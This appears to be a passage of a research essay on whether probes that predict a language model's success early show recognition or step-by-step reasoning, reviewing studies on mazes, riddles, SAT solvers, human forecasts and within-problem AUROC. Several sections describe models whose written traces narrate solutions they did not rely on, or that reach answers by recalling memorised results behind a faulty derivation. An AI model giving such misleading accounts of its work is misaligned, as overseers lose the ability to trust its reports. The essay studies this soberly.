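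Suppose a learner sees facts about a family, each giving a person, a relation and an attribute. Ann's mother and Ben's aunt are the same woman, Ruth, but the learner never sees her name. It sees that Ann's mother was born in Leeds and that Ben's aunt was too. If it then sees that Ann's mother is a nurse, it can predict that Ben's aunt is a nurse. The task has two hops, from "Ben's aunt" to Ruth and from Ruth to her job, but the learner only has to swap one phrase for another. Chang and colleagues call two such phrases functionally equivalent.

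A shared birthplace is weak evidence, since many people were born in Leeds. Chang and colleagues therefore count the contexts in which the learner has seen both phrases give the same answer, and call the required number *k*. Their main experiments used 50 symbols and random functions, so two unrelated phrases would agree by chance in one context about one time in 50, and in three contexts about one time in 125,000.

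Researchers trained a small model with the GPT-2 design on 10,000 examples and sorted new combinations by how many contexts supported the swaps they required. Combinations with more supporting contexts became accurate much sooner, and those with few still lagged after 50,000 rounds of training. The model needed more than one shared context in practice, although one was enough in principle to reach every test combination built from familiar parts, even with only 5,000 examples.

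Anyone with the training set can calculate *k* for a new question without running the model. A pattern matcher's success can therefore be predicted from its coverage, the set of inputs that swaps can reach. If language models are pattern matchers, we should expect early prediction to work, because a hidden state that reflected how much support a question has would predict success before the first token. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found, along which questions about Darwin and Einstein scored highest, could well be a signal of this kind.

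But this only shows that pattern matchers are predictable. It does not follow that predictable systems are pattern matchers.

#### How much data it needs

Chang and colleagues also worked out how many examples, *N*, a pattern matcher needs before it can handle every new combination of familiar parts. For a two-hop task with *n* symbols, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is enough that *N* grows like

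*n*^*c*, where *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

The exponent is 2 if the learner needs one shared context, 2.25 if it needs two, and approaches 2.5 as it needs more. When the learner needs at least two, smaller training sets are provably not enough for some two-hop tasks.

The measured exponent for the main model was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the data needed by about 4.8. For a three-hop task, the exponent was 2.58 and the factor about 6. The two-hop exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so on tasks like these a bigger pattern matcher needs about as many examples as a small one.

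#### When one input matters twice

Pattern matching works less well when the same input affects the answer by two routes, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. Suppose the questions are about what people call their relatives at home. Ann calls Ruth "Mum" and Ben calls her "Auntie Ruth", so "Ann's mother" and "Ben's aunt" are no longer interchangeable, although both phrases refer to her. The relation is needed both to identify Ruth and to choose the name, so the learner can only swap phrases that share a relation, such as "Ben's aunt" and "Carl's aunt".

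On a task with this structure, the model never reached perfect accuracy in normal training, even when the training set held 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. It reached 96% after 36,000 rounds, but its hidden states grouped phrases by both the hidden value and the second symbol, rather than by the hidden value alone. In the example, it would have one representation of Ruth for mothers and another for aunts. A probe that looked for a single representation of Ruth would probably miss both, so failing to find an intermediate result in the hidden states does not show that the model has nothing like it.

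Chang and colleagues then trained models to write the hidden value before the answer. Path ambiguity persisted, but the exponent for three hops fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the symbols now multiplied the data requirement by about 3.4. Two-hop, three-hop and five-hop tasks also needed similar amounts of data. Chang and colleagues suggest that writing turns a multi-hop task into a series of one-hop tasks. This poses a problem for the argument from early prediction, because the written text changed which questions the models could learn to answer, even though they had little besides pattern matching to rely on.

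Chang and colleagues chose random functions because these left the models few ways to generalise other than pattern matching. Real tasks have more structure. Someone who knows 7 × 8 and that order does not matter in multiplication also knows 8 × 7 without having seen it. Chang and colleagues class this use of general properties, and the reuse of one operation at different points in a problem, as mechanisms separate from pattern matching. Their experiments show what pattern matching can achieve alone, but not how much of a large model's success it explains.

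### When problems stop resembling the training data

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on puzzles with four-letter strings. One operation, which I will call L, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. The other, R, moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE would become EAPPL. Each puzzle required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the result of the first operation before giving the answer.

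| Trained on | Tested on | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | LL | 100% | 100% |
| LR, RL, RR | LL | 100% | 0.01% |
| LL, LR, RL | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| LR | RL | 0% | 100% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the model had practised L as both a first and a second operation, but never as both in the same puzzle. It wrote the first result correctly but then got the answer wrong almost every time. Two shifts of 13 places return each letter to where it began, so the right answer was the string in the question. Zhao and colleagues think the model continued as it would have for the most similar pair of operations it had seen.

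They interpret the last row as a correct answer reached through unfaithful reasoning. But L and R give the same result in either order, so a model that ignored the instruction and ran the operations in their familiar order would write the "wrong" intermediate string and still get the right answer. Such a model would have failed to follow instructions, but it could still be working in steps.

Other changes had similar effects. After training on strings of four letters, the model solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters. After training on two operations, it could not solve puzzles with one or three. Inserting extra tokens into the question also hurt performance, particularly among the letters and the names of the operations. A little further training on the new cases (a fraction of about 0.00015) quickly improved performance. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch, not a sign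 of general ability.

These models may be poor stand-ins for large ones. By default their hidden states contained 32 numbers, against 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger versions behaved similarly, but they too were trained only on this kind of puzzle. Training on three pairings of two operations does little to make a model learn operations as parts that combine freely, whereas a large model's training text contains many operations in many combinations. Zhao and colleagues say their findings extend to large models, but their experiments do not test this.

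This account would also be hard to test, because nobody can readily measure how far a given problem lies from everything a large model has read. Without such a measure, someone could explain any success by saying the problem resembled the training data, and any failure by saying it didn't. Chang and colleagues' *k* avoids this because it can be calculated in advance, but only for tasks of fixed length with a known training set.

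### Long traces for easy mazes

If a model adapted its work to the problem, we would expect short traces for easy problems and long ones for hard problems. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly by counting the operations A* needs to solve them. A* is a standard search algorithm that explores a grid square by square and favours squares that seem to lie on a short route to the goal.

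Palod and colleagues trained a model with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each with the record of an A* search (the trace) and the resulting path. The model solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes made by the same method, but found a valid path in only five of 100 grids with no walls. On some of these grids it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. The length of its traces roughly followed the length of the A* search on mazes like those in training, but not on a different type of maze. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how much computation it needs.

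The result is less clear than it sounds, because Palod and colleagues judge the relationship from scatter plots. The model also failed on 95 of the empty grids, so the lengths there mostly come from failed searches. It could not have scored 80% on new mazes by recalling whole solutions. It had learned some procedure for solving them, though the procedure broke down on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe another experiment that tests more directly what the text is for. Researchers trained maze models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were swapped, and dipped only when swapped and correct traces were mixed. A model cannot read a route through one maze from the record of another, so these models must have found their routes another way. This is good evidence for the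 weak conclusion about these models. It does not show that a model trained on correct traces also ignores them, since training only on useless text would push a model to do without it.

### Riddles, recall and people

Large models show some of the same dependence on familiar forms. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away, so there is nothing to explain.

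| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always treated it as if it still had a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version.

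This is the strongest evidence here that recognition can override the content of a question in large models. But no model ran in a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the test shows only how models respond when they answer almost immediately. The wording may also have misled them, because questions that end "How is that possible?" usually have a catch. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally.

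The pairs of original and altered riddles would make a good test for early prediction. If a probe responds to familiarity, it should predict success on the altered riddles because they look just like the originals, and it should often be wrong.

Models can also recall answers to mathematics problems instead of working them out. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that reach the correct answer through a faulty derivation. Some contained a "miracle step", a sudden jump from a failing derivation to the right result. When a model had to answer the problems behind these solutions without any working, it could produce the correct answer for 83% of them, compared with 63% for problems whose solutions had other kinds of fault. Many of the miracle-step problems were hard competition problems, which the 4-billion-parameter model solved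 less than 20% of the time even with a chain of thought. The study suggests that the model had memorised the answers. The sample included only solutions already known to be faulty, so the figures do not measure how often models recall answers in general.

People match patterns too. Studdiford and Lupyan told participants that some coffee was on the table and that someone turned on the stove, then asked whether the coffee would get warmer or colder. Most participants (79%) correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the question was about a stew instead of coffee. People who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong when they saw it again, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

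Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people do arithmetic and formal logic largely by learning procedures and carrying them out with pen and paper. If models are similar, writing may be how a pattern matcher manages to reason, in which case the text would help determine the answer. The strongest models also don't simply copy human habits. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the everyday questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with 71% for people, partly because the models avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan cannot say whether these models represent the situations more abstractly or just match patterns better.

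### Familiar steps in new orders

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that the two are ends of a spectrum. They produced both by training copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy learned to write each operation and the equation it leads to. Another learned to write only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". A third gave only the answer.

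The copy that wrote equations got 97.3% right. The copy that wrote only operations produced text that looked like a solution, but it got 58.7% right, barely more than the 56.4% of the copy that wrote no working. The operations-only copy also reached 16.6% of its correct answers after writing incorrect operations. It was recognizing patterns and then narrating a solution, or doing something very close to that.

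The text mattered a great deal for the copy that wrote equations. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from a different problem, this copy tended to drop its earlier work and solve the new equation. Corrupting text can do little harm if the answer doesn't depend on it, but this copy was easier to disrupt than the one that wrote only operations. When they replaced the model's next operation with a random one 30% of the time, it got 190 answers right, while the operations-only copy got 428.

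Their explanation is that a current equation contains everything needed for the next step, so the model can ignore what came before. It then has to learn individual steps, and there are far fewer of these than there are complete solutions. If *E* is the number of distinct steps, they prove that the average number of random examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the solutions is at most

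*E*/ε

With 1,000 distinct steps, 20,000 examples would be enough to cover 95% of the solutions, however many there are. In tests on artificial data, models learned more than 95% of the possible solutions after training on as little as one in a hundred billion of them.

A problem may be new as a whole even if every step it requires is familiar. We could then predict success from how well the training data covers those steps, but the model would still have to carry them out one after another.

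Larger models seem to work partly in this way. Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B access to only the prompt and the last 70 tokens of its own text while it solved GSM8K problems. It kept 75% of its usual accuracy, although its correct traces ran to more than 990 tokens. When it was given the prompt and 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, its accuracy fell to zero. The prompt was available both times, so it could not have been enough on its own to solve the problems. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, since a model without access to its last few words will struggle to write a coherent sentence.

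Proofs of open conjectures are the extreme case of a new solution. For example, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones.

A system that proves an open conjecture cannot have recalled the proof, because nobody had written one. It also cannot have settled the answer beforehand and added the steps afterwards, because the steps are the answer. A long argument in which each step depends on earlier ones is reasoning, even if the system produces each step by recognising a pattern. It is plausible that each step was familiar and only the arrangement was new, but that would not show that the system matched patterns rather than reasoned.

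We cannot tell from such proofs whether anyone could have predicted a run's success from its start. The early-prediction results come from much smaller models with public weights, working on problems with known answers.

### The premise that carries the weight

The riddles and the artificial puzzles make it likely that one pass often recognises a familiar form and responds to it. But the strong conclusion holds only if one pass never does anything else. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates reasoning from two simpler ways of getting an answer right. Memorisation reproduces a sequence of tokens from the training data, and comprehension, in the guide's sense, relies on learned associations that survive rewording. Both would count as recognition here. If a probe predicts success after the first pass, we still cannot tell whether that pass memorised, associated or calculated.

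In Greenblatt's tests, models apparently retrieved two numbers and added them without writing anything, which looks like calculation. If a model can calculate in one pass, an outcome may be fixed early because the model has already done some reasoning. The strong conclusion would then fail, because it assumes that whatever a model computes in one pass is recognition, but the weak conclusion could still hold.

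## The case that early prediction is compatible with reasoning

Suppose a solver works through every problem one step at a time and gets each step right with probability 0.98. A single wrong step ruins the answer. Half of its problems need 5 steps and half need 60, so its chances of success are

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904 on a short problem, and 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.298 on a long one.

Over 1,000 problems, we would expect roughly these results:

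| Problems | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with 5 steps | 452 | 48 |
| 500 with 60 steps | 149 | 351 |

A predictor that uses only the length of each problem would give short problems higher scores. There are 601 × 399 = 239,799 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 452 × 351 = 158,652 of these pairs, the success was on a short problem and the failure on a long one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 452 × 48 + 149 × 351 = 73,995 pairs, the two problems are equally long, and each tie counts as half correct.

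AUROC = (158,652 + ½ × 73,995) / 239,799 ≈ 0.82

David's probe reached about the same AUROC, 0.84, after four tokens. But this solver did every step, and nobody knew any of the answers in advance. The effect persists with a more accurate solver. If each step were right with probability 0.999, the solver would get about 97% of its problems right, and length alone would still give an AUROC of 0.72.

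Early prediction supports the argument for pattern recognition only if the outcome is largely fixed once the model has read the prompt, but an outcome can be predictable without being fixed. For example, a model might start a long problem with a 30% chance of success. Halfway through, its chance is 55% if every step so far was right and zero if any was wrong, so the result depends on the steps the model takes. The early forecast reflects the problem's difficulty but can't distinguish the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail.

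### Forecasting a search

Computer scientists make forecasts like this about programs that do search for their answers. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must hold. An example of a clause is "A is true, B is false or C is true". To prove that no choice of values works, a solver has to rule out every choice, though it can often rule out many at once.

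Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, studied random formulas that are especially hard for their size. Some choice of values nearly always satisfies a formula with few clauses per variable, but no choice satisfies one with many. At about 4.26 clauses per variable, the odds that a formula can be satisfied are even, and solvers take much longer. Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 such formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. At the largest size, a high-performance solver took a median of 10 hours.

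They then computed 61 features of each formula, leaving out any that could solve it, and trained a classifier to predict whether the formula could be satisfied. The classifier was right 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the formula's size, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy did not fall as the formulas got larger. For formulas with 550 variables, computing the features took about 41 seconds on average.

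Two features were enough for most of this accuracy. One measures whether variables appear about equally often in plain and negated form. The other comes from solving an easier version of the problem, in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1. It measures how much the variables' values differ in their distance from a whole number. Neither feature identifies values that satisfy the formula, but a decision tree with three outcomes, trained only on formulas with 100 variables, used them to exceed 65% accuracy at every size.

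A SAT solver's running time is predictable too. In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown trained separate models of running time for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, then combined them using the estimated probability that a formula is satisfiable.

An earlier study by the same group had predicted satisfiability with 86% accuracy on formulas with 400 variables. But some of its features could solve fairly small formulas, and a classifier can easily "predict" an answer that one of its inputs already contains. Xu and colleagues could remove those features. Researchers who probe a language model have no comparable way to remove partial solutions from its hidden states, so they can't tell as easily whether a probe is predicting the outcome of work the model hasn't done yet or detecting a partial solution.

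The parallel is imperfect in other ways. The classifier predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question, whereas most of the probes described so far predicted whether a model would get its answer right. This makes it more like the answer probes of Cox and colleagues. It also worked from the formula rather than the solver's internal state, so the solver had no access to the prediction, whereas a language model might use the information a probe finds in its hidden states. Still, the solver needed hours of search to settle questions that a trivial rule could guess correctly two times in three, and the rule's success does not show that the search played no part in reaching the answers.

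### What people can tell before they start

People often judge whether they can solve a problem before they try. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) separate reasoning from the processes that monitor it. In one of their examples, an engineer about to design a bridge is confident that she can do it because she has done similar jobs. They call this early confidence an initial judgment of solvability. She still has to compare materials and reject designs, and she finds that one design exceeds the budget.

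In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested whether such judgments are accurate. They gave students routine algebra problems, such as factoring *x*² + 6*x* + 9, and insight problems, which supposedly depend on a sudden realisation. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the student has to work out when they cover half of it (day 59). Metcalfe and Wiebe removed any problem that a student solved at once, then had the student rank five remaining problems of each type by how likely they thought they were to solve each one in four minutes.

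They measured accuracy with a statistic called gamma. Among all pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem, it is the share that the student ranked correctly minus the share ranked the wrong way round. This makes it easy to convert:

AUROC = (1 + gamma) / 2

Gamma was 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight problems, and the second figure was not significantly different from zero. Metcalfe and Wiebe also ranked the problems by how many students solved them, and used that ranking to predict each student's results. These are the converted scores:

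| Problems | Student's own ranking | Ranking by all students' success |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Insight | 0.54 | 0.89 |

While working, the students also rated their "warmth", or how close they felt to a solution, every 15 seconds. These ratings give some idea of how the solving went. Warmth tended to rise gradually on algebra problems, but on insight problems it rose little until the students found the solution. Their forecasts were therefore better on the problems they solved gradually, and we would expect the opposite if predictability were a sign that no steps were taking place.

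This does not show that gradual work improved the forecasts. The students had learned algebra at school, so they may have recognised the type of problem and remembered how they usually did on it. They would then have made the forecast by recognition and solved the problem by reasoning, a combination that the argument for pattern recognition does not account for.

A successful forecast does not necessarily show self-knowledge. In the last column of the table, a ranking based on how everyone did predicted a student's results better than the student did. The comparison slightly favors the ranking, since each student's own results made up about 2% of it, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

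People also judge problems by cues that can mislead them. Ackerman and Thompson report that people expect pronounceable anagrams such as HIWEN to be easier than unpronounceable ones such as HNWEI, although the pronounceable ones are harder. Familiar content makes people more confident in logic problems even when it hurts their performance. A person's forecast can therefore come from a feeling of familiarity even when solving the problem requires something else.

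They also found that people who give a quick answer and then have time to reconsider often keep it, so many correct answers were correct from the start. This finding favours the other side, because it suggests that some human deliberation may do little to change the answer. The human parallel therefore doesn't prove that early forecasts always precede real reasoning.

### Asking models to forecast themselves

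Language models can produce similar ratings. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for a "feeling of knowing" between 0 and 1 before they solved each of 100 problems. The prompt forbade any calculation or partial answer. Gemma 4's ratings predicted success hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. The AUROC was 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.82 for Gemini-3-Flash.

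These numbers are rough. One model, Trinity, scored 0.81 but solved only 4% of the problems, so its score depends on four successes. The problems included text, code and images, and a model could have scored well just by giving higher ratings to the kinds of problem it is usually good at. Cao and colleagues also showed each model its own rating before it began to solve, which may have affected its performance.

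One of Cao and colleagues' examples is more informative than their averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated an easy programming exercise 0.30 before attempting it. The task was to print one of three words depending on which of two hands was raised. Sonnet then solved it on the first attempt and rated its answer 0.99. Cao and colleagues explain that the first rating reflected whether the model knew that particular problem, not whether it could solve problems of that kind. If so, Sonnet solved a problem it did not recognise by working it out. We can't tell from one easy exercise how often that happens.

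Cao and colleagues also built a system that let Sonnet try again when its ratings from before and after an attempt were low. A separate step then chose among the answers. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the problems where Sonnet had been least confident after its first attempt, but fell from 67% to 64% where it had been most confident. The problems and the model's weights stayed the same, so a low rating did not mean that Sonnet was bound to fail.

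Without this system, the models did not consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low, so they could produce a useful forecast without acting on it. The ratings after an attempt were also a poor guide to which attempt was best, because they typically varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem.

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports conflicting results on whether models have it. The case for compatibility does not depend on the answer, because the solver at the start of this section was predictable without monitoring itself.

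### Planning before writing

If a model can tell in advance roughly what a solution will involve, its hidden states could be used to predict whether it will succeed before it has done most of the work. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such planning in small models trained from scratch on artificial word problems.

Each problem described how a set of quantities depended on one another, with the sentences in random order. Some of the quantities were irrelevant to the question. For example, the task might be to find *Y*, given that *X* = 3 + 2, *E* = 3 + *X* and *Y* = *X* + 2. The shortest solution is to compute *X* and then *Y*, ignoring *E*. All the training solutions were the shortest possible. The arithmetic used only remainders after division by 23, so that large numbers would not be an obstacle.

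After training on solutions of up to 21 operations, the main model, which had 12 layers, solved 84% of new problems that needed 32. Solutions with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion possible forms, and Ye and colleagues kept the forms used in testing out of the training set. The model can't have got these answers by recalling whole solutions.

The model also almost never computed an unnecessary quantity. Ye and colleagues tested whether it had identified the necessary ones before writing any of the solution. They stopped it at the end of the question, added the name of a quantity to the text, and trained a nearly linear probe to predict whether the answer depended on that quantity. The probe was right 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% of the time on those with 32. Similar probes showed that the model represented which quantities depended on which even before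 it had processed the question.

This method has a weakness, because adding a quantity's name gives the model another chance to compute. The model might not work out whether a quantity is needed until it is given the name, in which case it could be choosing each next quantity as it goes, without a full list in its hidden states. Either way, it worked through the dependencies without writing that part down, so it was doing hidden reasoning about what to write.

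#### How the plan relates to mistakes

Ye and colleagues linked errors in the hidden states to two kinds of mistake. In the harmless kind, the model wrote unnecessary steps in an otherwise correct solution, which sometimes happened when they replaced the question in a problem with a new one. In roughly four out of five of these cases on the harder problems, the probe had classified the unnecessary quantity as needed before the model began to write.

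Wrong answers were associated with a different error, in which the model tried to compute a quantity before it had everything the calculation required. Ye and colleagues tested for this with a probe that predicted, at the end of each sentence of the solution, which quantities were ready to compute. The probe was normally about 99% accurate, but on the harder problems its accuracy was 57% to 64% for the first quantity the model got wrong. In about four in ten of these cases, then, the hidden states represented the quantity as ready when it was not.

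Ye and colleagues could predict unnecessary steps before the model wrote its first word, but they measured the errors associated with wrong answers during the solution. This is consistent with a model whose success depends partly on what happens while it writes the solution. The evidence is correlational, because they did not change the hidden states to see whether the written steps would change too.

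They report that GPT-4 and GPT-4o make similar mistakes, though they could not probe those models. Later research on other models is consistent with a plan that does not yet contain the answer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* could not recover the final answer just before its model wrote out its reasoning, while Merzouk and colleagues could roughly predict a response's length at that point. Neither study looked for a list of needed quantities, so it remains uncertain whether large models plan the way these small ones seem to.

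A probe for success could draw on such a plan. If the hidden states reflect that a problem needs 32 operations rather than 5, they contain the information that made the solver described at the start predictable. Ye and colleagues did not train a probe to predict success, so this is a possible explanation of early prediction, not a finding of theirs.

### How much one pass can do

This kind of planning itself takes several steps, because the model has to follow the chain of dependencies back from the question to find out whether *Y* depends on a distant quantity. Ye and colleagues probed each layer of a 20-layer model and found that early layers encoded which quantities close to the question were needed, while later layers also encoded this for quantities up to eight links back.

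Models with more layers also solved more problems, even when they were smaller overall. On the hardest problems, which had 32 operations, a wide 4-layer model got 27% right, while a narrow 20-layer model with about half as many parameters got 87% right. Both models wrote out their solutions, but they still had to compute internally what to write next.

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence in one forward pass. If every layer could carry out one step that depends on the previous one, a 20-layer model could do 20 such steps in a pass, or up to 2,000 while writing 100 tokens. A longer prompt would not raise the limit of 20 per pass, since all its tokens go through the same 20 layers.

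The number of layers is only a rough limit on the number of steps. Ye and colleagues point out that one layer may perform more than one step, perhaps less accurately. Many long calculations can also be rearranged to need fewer steps in sequence. Adding 64 numbers one after another takes 63 sequential additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, and keeps adding the results in pairs, needs only six rounds.

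Estimating the chance of getting a long calculation right can take far fewer steps than doing the calculation. Suppose a prompt gives a model a six-digit number and asks it to square the number, add 1, keep the last six digits, and repeat this 60 times. Each round needs the result of the one before, and there is no obvious shortcut, so the model might be unable to finish in one pass. But reading "60 times" is enough to give it good evidence that it is less likely to succeed than if the prompt had said "5 times".

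The first pass may have produced only an estimate and a plan for the first few steps, leaving the decisive work for the trace. Afzal and colleagues' results suggest this, because when Llama was forced to answer without a trace, it failed most of the Olympiad problems that it solved with one.

Still, a calculation that a person would need to write down isn't necessarily too long for a model to do in one pass. Greenblatt's models retrieved and added facts without writing out the steps, and Ward and colleagues estimate that newer models can do much longer tasks without a chain of thought. As models become able to do more in their hidden states, a problem's length becomes weaker evidence that the model solved it in the trace.

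### What each account predicts

The argument so far shows that early prediction is compatible with reasoning, but it is not evidence that reasoning occurs. The solver at the start reasons only because we stipulated that it does. We could replace it with a machine that has memorised the answers to 90.4% of the short problems and 29.8% of the long ones, and length would predict its success with the same AUROC of 0.82.

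Bayes' rule makes the point more general. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how likely each one makes it:

new odds = old odds × Pr(evidence if reasoning) / Pr(evidence if recognition)

A probe is likely to predict success early whether a model reasons or pattern-matches, so early prediction barely changes the odds between the two accounts. To tell them apart, we need tests where they predict different results. Three are fairly practical: forcing the model to stop early and checking its answers, corrupting a written step and seeing how it responds, and giving it unfamiliar problems made up of familiar steps.

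None of these tests is decisive alone. A model that reasons in writing might notice a corrupted step and repair it, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the text. Nor does a changed answer prove reasoning, because a model that recognises patterns might treat the corrupted text as a new cue. A model can also keep reasoning in its hidden states while it writes, so forced answers may improve later in the trace even if the written words contribute nothing. Changing hidden states as well as text would help to separate these cases. The table shows what we would expect if each account were true on its own, although a real model may combine them.

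| Test | Recognition, then narration | Hidden reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Matches the final answer from the start | Matches once the hidden computation is done, which may be before the trace or partway through it | Often differs until the model has written the steps it needs |
| Corrupted step | Final answer stays the same | Final answer mostly stays the same, but changes if someone alters the right hidden state | Later steps and the final answer follow the error, unless the model corrects it |
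| Unfamiliar problem with familiar steps | Fails, or gives the answer to a similar familiar problem | Succeeds if the steps fit into the available passes | Succeeds if the model can carry out each step, with lower odds on longer problems |

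## Whether the early signal describes the problem or the attempt

The solver that gets each step right 98% of the time is predictable only because some of its problems are longer than others. On a third view, early prediction in real models mostly works the same way. A probe detects information in the hidden states about how hard a problem is for the model, which gives little indication of how any particular attempt will go. If so, early prediction does not help show whether a model is using recognition or reasoning.

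Testing whether an early signal describes the problem or the attempt requires repeated attempts at the same problem. If a model tries a problem ten times and succeeds four times, the problem is equally hard each time, so the difference between the four successes and the six failures must lie in the attempts. Within-problem evaluation tests how well a predictor distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same problem.

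### Splitting the AUROC

AUROC is the average credit that a predictor earns over all pairs of a success and a failure. Bulut divides these pairs into those from the same problem and those from different problems. If λ is the share from the same problem, the overall or "pooled" score is a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

To find λ, suppose the model has *s*ᵢ successes and *f*ᵢ failures on problem *i*. That problem supplies *s*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ pairs. With *S* successes and *F* failures overall, there are *S* × *F* pairs, so

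λ = (*s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + …) / (*S* × *F*)

If the model attempts each problem only once, no problem has both a success and a failure, so every product is zero, and λ is too. The pooled score is then based entirely on comparisons between different problems, as in David's study.

A predictor that uses only the problem text gives every attempt at a problem the same score. Correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem are therefore always tied, so the predictor's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well it predicts difficulty.

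*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor scores every attempt by its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easier task, failure on the harder | 81 | 81 |
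| Success on the harder task, failure on the easier | 1 | 0 |
| Both attempts at the same task | 18 | 9 |

The predictor gets 90 credits from 100 pairs, an AUROC of 0.90, without using any information from the attempts. λ is 0.18 here, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was about 0.0007. Ranking all the same-task pairs correctly there, instead of half of them, would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled score.

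A high pooled score can come from information about the problem or about the attempt, since a predictor that accurately predicted how each attempt would end would also do well on pairs from different problems. To tell which kind of information produced the score, researchers can compare attempts at the same problem or check whether hidden states improve on a good question-only baseline, and Bulut did both.

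### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut began with 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 91,573 problems, and predicted each attempt's success from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the prediction was just that attempt's outcome. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes.

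When one of two attempts at a problem succeeds and the other fails, this predictor gives the successful attempt a score of 0, because the other attempt failed, and gives the failed attempt a score of 1. It therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, yet it still reaches 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 difficult science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had attempted 256 times each.

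These results show that difficulty could produce the published scores, but not that it did, because this predictor had access to the outcomes of other attempts, whereas a probe has to estimate difficulty from hidden states.

### Rebuilding David's probe

For a more direct test, Bulut built a close copy of David's probe, which had reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. Bulut used a public collection of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's attempts at 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts per problem, and ran the stored text through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states.

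The pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, nearly the same as David's. Bulut then checked whether the same probe could separate successes from failures within each of the 22 problems that had a useful mixture of both.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
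| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

Among attempts at the same problem, the probe did no better than chance at any of the ten points tested. The 95% interval after four tokens ran from 0.466 to 0.527, so any average effect there is probably small. Two attempts can hardly diverge in four tokens, so the result at 512 tokens is more informative. But the model could write up to 32,000 tokens, so even 512 may be near the start of an attempt.

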